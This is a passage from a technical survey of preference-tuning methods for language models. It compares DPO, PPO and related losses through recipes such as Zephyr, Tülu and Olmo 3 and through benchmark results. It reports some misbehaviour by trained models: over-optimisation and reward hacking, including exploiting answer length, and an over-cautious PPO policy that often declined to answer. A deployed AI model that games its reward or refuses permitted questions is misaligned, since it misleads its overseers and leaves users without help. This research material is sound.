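| Method | Institutions and date | Reward model | Sampling in the loop | Reference model | Paired data | Separate SFT stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | OpenAI, 2019–2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the reward model | Usually |
| Chain of Hindsight | UC Berkeley, Feb 2023 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
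| RRHF | Alibaba, Tsinghua, Apr 2023 | Yes, or other rankings | Before | No | Ranked answers | Optional |
| RAFT | Hong Kong UST, Illinois, Apr 2023 | Yes | Between rounds | Optional | For the reward model | Usually |
| SLiC-HF, tournament | Google, May 2023 | Ranking model | Before | No | For the ranking model | Yes |
| SLiC-HF, direct | Google, May 2023 | Only to pick a checkpoint | No | No | Yes | Yes |
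| DPO | Stanford, May 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| IPO | Google DeepMind, Oct 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| KTO | Stanford, Contextual AI, Feb 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | Usually |
| ORPO | KAIST, Mar 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SimPO | Virginia, Princeton, May 2024 | No | No | No | Yes | Usually |

### How much the choice of loss matters

The KTO, ORPO and SimPO teams each found their own method at least as good as its rivals, but they used different models, data and judges, so their results don't provide a ranking. The KTO team concludes that no single loss is best in every setting. Lambert writes in his textbook that the starting model and training data matter far more than the choice among these and other variants, but he is judging other people's experiments rather than reporting a controlled comparison of all the losses.

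Yuan and colleagues varied the data and the loss separately in their tests of RRHF, which allows a rough comparison of their effects. When they trained Alpaca only on the two replies that come with each Anthropic prompt, the average reward was −1.31. Adding four answers sampled from Alpaca itself raised it to about −1.02, while removing the ranking term from the loss lowered the reward by only 0.11. The starting model affected the reward mainly through the answers it wrote. Plain LLaMA, Alpaca and an Alpaca model that had been fine-tuned further all scored −1.31 when trained on the same replies, but LLaMA scored well below Alpaca when each supplied its own samples.

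By 2025 and 2026, researchers were paying more attention to how to build the preference pairs. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) experimented with Tülu 3 8B, which solved 76.0% of a set of school maths problems. They took chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and rejected answers from a 1-billion-parameter one, both weaker than Tülu. SFT lowered the score to 70.3% with the 3B model's answers and to 46.4% with the 1B model's. DPO on the pairs raised the original score to 81.5%. They attribute this to the gap in quality between the two answers, which they say matters more than how good the better one is.

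The earlier Tülu 3 recipe, published in November 2024, recommended including some answers from the model being tuned, so that training would act on text it was likely to write. Two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, instead used pairs with a chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Lambert says the two teams arrived at this pairing independently. The experiment with Tülu 3 8B used only DPO on the pairs, so it shows that data can matter a great deal but not whether KTO or SimPO would have done better.

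The effect of the starting model is harder to predict. Geng and Lambert describe a case in which one SFT model scored below another but did far better after both were trained with DPO. A group that picks its starting model by SFT score alone can therefore pick the wrong one.

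## How DPO spread through open model training

The DPO paper came out in May 2023 with a loss that can be written in a few lines of code, but the first DPO model to attract wide attention, Zephyr-β, did not appear until October. Lambert attributes the delay to the time it took people to work out which data to use and to discover that DPO needs "surprisingly low" learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model's parameters.

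### Pairs judged by GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, an open group that wanted to try DPO on a chat model had little preference data to choose from. Anthropic's dialogues contained replies from an unknown model, and OpenAI's comparisons covered only summaries. In October, Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from models such as Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 rather than human judges rated each answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness.

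DPO trains on pairs of answers, so for *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) had to reduce each set of four rated answers to a chosen one and a rejected one. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random, instead of always using the worst answer, to add variety and make the task harder for the model.

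### Zephyr-β

The Zephyr team worked at Hugging Face and used the company's TRL library, which by then included DPO. Six of the seven people the paper credits with TRL also worked on Zephyr. The team published its code, data and training settings in an "alignment handbook", so others could rerun the whole procedure.

Hugging Face's Zephyr team started from Mistral 7B, which they considered the strongest base model of its size. For supervised fine-tuning they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. The first model trained on the full set made capitalisation mistakes and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

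The Zephyr team then ran DPO for three passes over the UltraFeedback pairs, with β at 0.1, 32 pairs per batch and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of their SFT rate. Lambert's November 2023 Interconnects post, *RLHF progress*, gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ as the usual default in machine learning, which is 600 times higher. But Rafailov and colleagues had already published a rate of 10⁻⁶, twice Zephyr's, in May 2023. The Zephyr recipe's contribution was to show that such a low rate worked on a general chat model.

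Each experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. AlpacaFarm's best PPO runs had taken under 16 GPU-hours, not counting the reward model, so DPO probably appealed as much for its simplicity as for the compute it needed.

The team tested what each stage contributed. It used an early version of AlpacaEval, which measures the percentage of a model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to text-davinci-003's.

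| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (Zephyr-β) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

Without SFT, the model did not learn the chat format and kept writing the markers that open a new turn. Fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers made the SFT model worse, while DPO on pairs from the same dataset improved it. One pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by less than the margin of error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe the increase as large on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. After that pass, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, a sign of heavy overfitting, but further passes did not lower its benchmark scores. In the Interconnects post, Lambert cautions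 that people often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise.

Zephyr-β's best-known result was its MT-Bench score of 7.34, which beat the 6.86 of Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model that had gone through RLHF with a large amount of human feedback. The SFT model had already scored 6.64 before DPO, so most of Zephyr-β's performance came from Mistral 7B and the SFT data. Zephyr-β remained much weaker than commercial models at maths and coding.

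### Tülu 2 and the 70-billion-parameter run

Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether their method would work on much larger models. The next month, a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried it on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting models, Tülu 2. The group fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 326,154 examples, then trained it with DPO, using Zephyr's settings and its version of UltraFeedback.

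Lambert had worked on both projects. He recalls that the first 70-billion-parameter run converged and performed very well, the first time in his career that a first run had succeeded. The run took about seven days on a 512-core system of TPU chips, which Google had provided free. Ivison and colleagues call it the first stable demonstration of DPO at this size. They describe the low learning rate as "required for stable and effective DPO training", though they do not report what happened at higher rates. Lambert thought the rate was clearly necessary but suspected that something about UltraFeedback also helped.

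The table gives scores before and after DPO. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average answer length | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 1,248 → 1,437 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 1,011 → 1,414 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores at every model size and made answers longer. It barely changed scores on factual knowledge or programming. The multilingual score fell steeply in the two larger models, probably because the training data was mostly English. This drop lowered the 70B model's average over seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1.

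AlpacaEval was also a poor guide to overall quality. Tülu 2 70B with DPO beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, 95.1 to 91.2, but scored 7.89 to GPT-4's 9.18 on MT-Bench. Zephyr-β scored 90.6 on AlpacaEval in its own paper and 86.3 in the Tülu 2 paper, which used a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge. That 4.3-point difference is about as large as Zephyr's whole gain from DPO.

GPT-4 had rated the answers in UltraFeedback and was now the judge in both benchmarks. Lambert says this could count as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. UltraFeedback also included prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and this overlap was easier to detect. Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons for any model trained on UltraFeedback.

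The 7-billion-parameter models Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 had nearly the same DPO settings and preference data, so their differences must come mainly from what they were like before DPO. On ToxiGen, a test that tries to provoke hateful text about particular groups, 64% of Zephyr-β's answers were toxic. Tülu 2's figure was 7% before DPO and 0.5% after. Lambert links Zephyr-β's result to the removal of refusals from its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

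Xwin-LM, an open model from that autumn, was trained with PPO on machine-made preferences. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 95.6 on AlpacaEval, as high as Tülu 2. But its makers published few details, and Lambert reports that people criticised them for it. Anyone who wanted to repeat the result had a complete recipe for DPO but not for Xwin-LM.

### Adoption by companies

In the same post, Lambert wrote that he had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and that at least one company had tried it and decided against it. But in 2024, Meta used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia used it for Nemotron-4 340B. Both companies had the computing power to run PPO, so a shortage of hardware does not explain their choice. In his lecture, Lambert lists other advantages of direct methods, which are simpler and more stable and let a team quickly try out changes to the data.

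In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the typical open recipe of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to maths problems. By contrast, they write, closed recipes of the time used many stages of RLHF.

Companies have since changed both DPO itself and its place in the training sequence. For Nemotron 3, in December 2025, Nvidia combined DPO with another direct method, Binary Classifier Optimization, in a single offline stage. Nvidia scored the data for this stage with a reward model, which DPO had removed from training. Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, used a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length, with some newly generated answers in the training data, before a final round of RLVR.

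Other recent recipes skip DPO, including those for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two large open-weight models from early 2026 that Lambert lists as going from SFT straight to reinforcement learning. He regards DPO as a path to a solid model "but not to the best model". He thinks it works well when the training data comes from many different teacher models, but that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that reach higher scores.

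### Weak answers in good pairs

Once the training code and settings were public, the preference pairs became the main thing left to improve. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, expanded the UltraFeedback approach. The institute collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of 22 models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. Some of the answers came from the model being tuned. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the best became the chosen one and a lower-scoring one the rejected one. The scoring cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt.

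*Tulu 3* (2024) lists public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in sizes from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, so a researcher could replace one stage and keep the others. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the prompts but replaced the preference data. They took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

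Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the SFT model scored 57.2. DPO on the original Tülu 3 pairs raised this to 63.0, and DPO on the Qwen pairs raised it to 63.4. The Qwen pairs also matched the original data for another open model, OLMo 2 7B, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a similar average of 62.9.

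The paper describes the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as no stronger than the model it helped to train, which is true on average (57.5 and 57.2). But on the competition problems in MATH, the Qwen model scored 63.1 and the SFT model 31.2, so the SFT model could learn a good deal from it there. Pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B with those of a 0.5B model gives a cleaner test of whether weaker models can improve a stronger one. The 1.5B model solved 66.2% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, almost ten points fewer than the SFT model, yet DPO on these pairs raised the SFT model's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. The pairs from two small Llama models, described earlier, had raised it to 81.5%.

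Geng and colleagues isolated the effect by counting the bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average before they trained it on answers with two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

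SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO amplified the difference between preferred and rejected responses far beyond anything in the data, until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. A consistent difference in quality can therefore make a model better than its teachers, but a difference in style or length can be amplified in the same way.

The paper also proves a version of the result for a simple classifier, represented by an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Accuracy depends only on the angle between this arrow and the correct one. A student that is 36° off is right 80% of the time, while teachers that are 60° and 72° off are right 67% and 60% of the time. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' arrows. Part of that difference points in the correct direction, because the better teacher's arrow is closer to it. The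 rest comes from the teachers' errors, which in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular to the student's errors and so rarely make them worse. The student must stop training before the teachers' errors build up. The proof uses a simplified loss without DPO's weight or reference model, so it suggests why the method works in language models but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also improved results, but added little beyond roughly the level of the model being trained.

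Training on two of the datasets made the model worse, even though their chosen answers were better than their rejected ones. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both answers in a pair fell during training. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were better than its own. They leave open what, besides the size of the quality gap, determines whether a dataset improves the model.

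The findings complicate the advice from Tülu 3. None of the Qwen answers came from the model being tuned, yet the results matched those of a dataset that included such answers. A recipe can therefore work without them, but the study did not test whether adding them to the Qwen pairs would have helped.

### Preference tuning inside a full pipeline

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released in late 2025 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, included DPO in a complete training recipe. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* gives the order as SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. According to Geng and Lambert, the team fixed its DPO stage by changing the preference data. The team included weak models' answers among those the judge scored, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs ranked by model size alone. Zephyr's developers had deliberately avoided always rejecting the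 worst answer. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams both applied DPO to reasoning traces, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer.

Geng and Lambert also list problems they had not expected from the research paper. Some came from the teachers' answers. For example, the tuned models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The models did better on tests for invented facts but seemed to invent more, which the researchers traced to a bias towards longer answers. They also found the effects of mixing prompts from different sources baffling.

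The work was also organised differently at Olmo 3's scale, where preference tuning was one stage in a pipeline whose other parts were changing at the same time, rather than a single experiment on a fixed starting model as in the DPO paper.

The last group of problems came mostly from the training software rather than from preferences. When the training loss went wrong in a large run, the fixes were in the GPU communication settings, the way the software split the model across GPUs, and details of the forward pass. A group training at this size needs engineers who can debug all the software underneath DPO's loss.

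## What direct methods lose compared with PPO

DPO removed the sampling and the reward model that made PPO compute-intensive, and in 2024 several groups measured what training lost as a result. A DPO policy never learns from its own new answers. Training can make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one. Training for too long can also make the model worse, and there is no separate reward model to check its answers.

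### Training on answers the policy did not write

A preference dataset covers a tiny part of what a model could write, and the DPO loss depends only on the answers in it. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Two raters compared A with B and disagreed, and nobody rated C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is 0.693 both for a policy that writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, and for one that writes A and B 5% of the time each and C 90% of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use a similar case to show that the loss can have infinitely many minima, some of which favour answers nobody rated. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two short sequences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both sequences became less likely, and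 the network put substantial probability on sequences outside the data.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) proves that every policy RLHF can reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In the paper's counterexample, the reference model assigns 50% probability each to the chosen and rejected answers and 0% to a third answer. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the rejected answer's probability is zero, even if the policy writes the third answer 90% of the time. RLHF rules out this policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

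The proof relies on that 0%, which a language model never assigns. If the probability is positive, a reward model not trained on the third answer could overrate it, and the RLHF optimum could then favour it too. In practice, PPO differs from DPO because it samples such answers during training, so the KL penalty counts any shift towards them. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight answers to each, DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 11% to 23%. Their reward model also overrated unrated answers, but the penalty kept PPO from exploiting this.

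In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much training on fresh answers matters by running the same IPO loss offline and online. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model stood in for human raters and relabelled every pair in four public datasets. In the offline runs, the policy trained on those pairs. In the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same labelled pairs, then chose between new answers that the policy wrote as it trained. The gold model judged the results.

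At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers pooled a sweep of settings for the offline runs but used one fixed setting online, which if anything favoured offline training.

They then tested several explanations. One was that online training covers a wider variety of answers. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, and light shuffling did no harm. The order matters because the policy trains on each answer at about the time it would have written it.

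Training on better answers did not close the gap either. When both answers in each pair came from a finished online policy, the offline policy improved only slightly on the SFT model. Taking at least one answer from the SFT model helped more. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used older T5 models with 770 million parameters, and Tang and colleagues did not run PPO, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current chat models.

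### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Each DPO update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, but the loss depends only on how far the gap between their log-probabilities has moved in the chosen answer's favor. In the pair worked through earlier, the reference model's log-probabilities were −42 for the chosen answer and −36 for the rejected one. If training takes the policy to −60 and −65, the gap has moved by 11. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.29, but the chosen answer becomes about 66 million times less likely. Over 50 tokens, that makes each token about 30% less likely on average. The probability lost by both answers has to go to other answers, which the dataset does not contain.

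Tang and colleagues saw the chosen answers become less likely in every kind of run, most strongly offline. Even so, their offline policies improved for a time during this decline. Rafailov and colleagues explain why some decline is normal. Groups usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers look much like samples from it. Any change to the policy must then make them less likely on average, for the same reason that a KL divergence can't be negative. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen answers lost probability, and fell only after that probability had dropped further.

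The harm depends on which answers gain the probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and documents cases in which probability moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. In one set of experiments, training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests made it refuse them less often. The paper attributes this to similarity between the two answers in a pair. If both are refusals, one polite and one curt, an update that makes the curt one less likely can also make the polite one less likely, because the model represents them in nearly the same way. Answers that comply with the request then gain the probability that the refusals lose.

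The researchers turned this into a measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two answers. Dropping the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. The filter needs no new labels, reward model or sampled answers, so it is among the remedies for DPO's weaknesses that take the least labor and compute.

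### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far RLHF can push up a reward before the answers get worse. A fixed "gold" reward model labelled pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained a second reward model on those labels, then optimised against it while tracking the gold score. The gold score's decline followed smooth curves that changed predictably with the size of the second model.

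DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once. IPO held up best, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

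The win rates fit a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The formula peaks when log d equals a/b − 1. But a simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so the match doesn't establish that the decline has the same cause in direct methods as in reinforcement learning.

These policies exploit answer length, among other features. Earlier work found that answers keep getting longer during DPO training after the win rate stops improving. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, which changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the models still deteriorated. Length and the implicit reward were most strongly linked in the smallest model, which suggests that weaker models rely more on simple features of the data.

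The training curves don't show the decline. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. Tang and colleagues likewise found that their offline policies became better than the online ones at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing them. The Fudan group had found that PPO's reward curve can mislead too, so both methods need an outside check. For DPO that means sampling answers at several checkpoints and paying a judge to compare them, which costs far less than sampling throughout training.

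A fixed dataset spares DPO the instabilities of PPO's value network, but the Pythia results show that it does not prevent over-optimisation. *BiasGRPO* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in language models, still describes DPO as less prone to reward hacking and instability than reinforcement learning because its dataset is fixed.

### DPO and PPO on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company OpenPsi, compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterated DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or test program labels them, and another round of DPO follows. The table gives the main results. In the safety tests, other researchers' evaluation models judged the answers, and helpfulness is measured relative to an existing model called Beaver. APPS and CodeContests are sets of competitive programming problems.

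| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 7B: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, 7B: safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, 7B: helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS introductory problems, 34B: solved in five attempts | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS competition problems, 34B: solved in five attempts | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
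| CodeContests, 34B: solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue experiment is the closest to ordinary RLHF, but its result is the least decisive. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties, a margin that could be due to chance. Human judges also favored PPO, 45 to 29, but agreed with GPT-4 on only about 60% of comparisons.

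DPO's safety depended heavily on its starting model and on which preference pairs it was trained on. The first DPO model, trained from an SFT model that had learned only from Alpaca data, gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8% and also made the answers more helpful. Also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell from 2.46 to −2.86, the figure in the table. PPO reached 99.5% from the Alpaca starting point with no filtering. With both filters applied, however, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04 because the reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy often declined to answer.

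DPO's worst results were in programming. After one pass through CodeContests, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved nothing. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the policy had not written. Two programs for the same problem may also look very similar, which is the condition that leads to likelihood displacement, but Xu and colleagues did not test for it. Test cases checked the programs and gave PPO a nearly perfect reward, so these tasks are closer to RLVR than to learning from human preferences. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than SFT's 30.0%.

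Defenders of PPO or direct methods can blame a bad result on poor tuning, and the same experiments support both complaints. PPO with a batch size of 64 cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. A group that stopped there would have concluded that PPO doesn't work. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

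Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly than PPO. They used one learning rate, twice Zephyr's, and varied mainly the batch size. They trained DPO for two passes over the data on the dialogue and safety tasks, while for PPO they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. The Pythia models' performance often peaked within the first pass, so some of these DPO models may have trained for too long.

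### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from the Allen Institute and University of Washington team behind Tülu 2, tuned both methods, trying three values each of β and the learning rate for DPO and several KL weights and batch sizes for PPO. It started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model, changed one factor at a time, and averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks grouped by skill.

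| Change | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 | |
| DPO on the best of 14 datasets (UltraFeedback) | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on the same data | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model instead of 13B | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with extra maths and programming prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

DPO on good data accounts for 4.2 points, or 70%, of the best model's 6-point gain. Across the 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data gave the lowest score, 5 points below the SFT model's, so DPO on the wrong data can make a model worse.

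PPO beat DPO on all five datasets the team used to compare them, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and 0.7 on average. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher on programming and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average safety gain of 2.3 came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2023, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better on Llama 3, but DPO's reported score is lower.

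PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, which helped in maths. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the team's best model solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% after SFT. Using a mix of general, maths and programming prompts did not improve the overall average.

This improvement took much more training time. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus roughly ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers took up over 95% of PPO's training time. The team cut a PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers in batches eight times as large, which meant the policy trained on slightly out-of-date text. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The settings that averaged 61.7 here had scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so variation between runs may be nearly half as large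 as PPO's lead.

None of these results supports the 2023 finding that DPO outperforms PPO, but papers still repeat it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), for example, cites the original DPO paper as evidence that PPO does worse. Its other objections to PPO, that the value network takes extra resources and that PPO is sensitive to its settings, are better supported.

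### What the remedies cost

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but, like PPO, trains on answers from the current policy. In the procedure described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the current policy generates several answers per prompt at each step, and a reward model scores them. The best becomes the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one, and the policy takes a DPO update before generating the next batch. This avoids PPO's value network and its errors, but brings back the reward model and the risk that the policy will exploit it.

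It also brings back most of PPO's running time. Each prompt needs at least two sampled answers, while PPO can work with one, and sampling took nearly all of the time in the Allen Institute's runs. It mainly saves memory. The table uses the earlier count for networks of 7 billion parameters, which includes gradients and running averages but not activations.

| Method | When the policy writes answers | Reward model | Memory during training |
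|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Never | None | 56 GB |
| Iterated DPO | Before each round | To label new pairs | 56 GB |
| Online DPO | At every step | Throughout | 70 GB |
| PPO | At every step | Throughout | 112 GB |

Iterated DPO is easier to fit on small machines because a group can sample, score and train in turn, without holding the reward model in memory during the updates. In the Tsinghua safety experiments, 86.7% of answers were safe after the first round and 99.7% after the second, but they remained much less helpful than PPO's. In dialogue, iteration closed about three-fifths of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO. On programming problems, the model still did worse than SFT after iteration, even with labels from test cases.

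DPO can be attractive when sampling is especially slow, because a single round of sampling can be enough. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that carries out research tasks over many steps. Its developers chose DPO to avoid the high cost of online reinforcement learning. They had the SFT model attempt each task several times and another language model score the attempts. They then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. The pairs come from the model being trained, as Tang and colleagues would recommend, but they go out of date as that model changes.

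Using better pairs from elsewhere takes even fewer resources, though the evidence on them conflicts. Tang and colleagues' results favour pairs that include an SFT answer, but the Qwen pairs used to tune Tülu 3 did not include one. The two studies used different losses, models and measures of quality, and neither tested the other's recipe.

By 2026 the open question was why iteration helps. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, takes it as established that iterated DPO generally beats the offline version on academic benchmarks. In his controlled experiments, a key reason, besides the new answers, was the explicit preference model that labels each round. His method, DP3O, trains such a model once and then trains the policy offline to match its predicted probabilities. A prediction that 70% of people would prefer an answer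 carries more information than a single vote for it, and Zhang shows that this gives a tighter theoretical bound on the policy's error. DP3O would bring back the need for one extra model but not for repeated sampling.

Tang and colleagues' result on shuffled data is evidence against relying on the preference model alone, because a preference model had labelled all those pairs and the offline policy still did worse than the online one on most datasets. But the labels recorded only which answer won, not how likely it was to win, so the test does not rule out a gain from DP3O's probabilities.

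## How reinforcement learning became feasible again in open tools

DPO avoids PPO's overhead by dropping reinforcement learning. In February 2024, two research groups kept reinforcement learning and studied which parts of PPO are necessary for training language models.

### Dropping the value network

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that language models mostly don't need PPO's protections against noisy updates. Those protections suit policies that start out almost random, where one noisy update can ruin a run. After pretraining and SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy. PPO's value network reduces the noise further, but its errors do more harm than the noise it removes.

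The group, most of whom worked at Cohere, tested this on Llama 7B by varying λ, which balances the value network's estimates against the rewards that actually followed. The reward was highest with λ at 1, which relies on the actual rewards, and fell with each lower value. They also turned off PPO's clipping, which had affected the loss less than 5% of the time in their runs, and this did no harm.

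They then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treated a whole answer as one decision instead of one decision per token. Each answer's update is

(R − baseline) · ∇log π(answer|x)

where R is the reward minus the KL penalty for the whole answer. In the leave-one-out version (RLOO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average R of the others. Suppose four answers to one prompt have R values of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The baseline for the best answer is the average of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.67, so its weight is 1.33. The other weights are 0, −0.67 and −0.67. Adding 10 to all four rewards changes none of these weights, so RLOO doesn't depend on where a reward model sets its zero point, and there is no value network to train.

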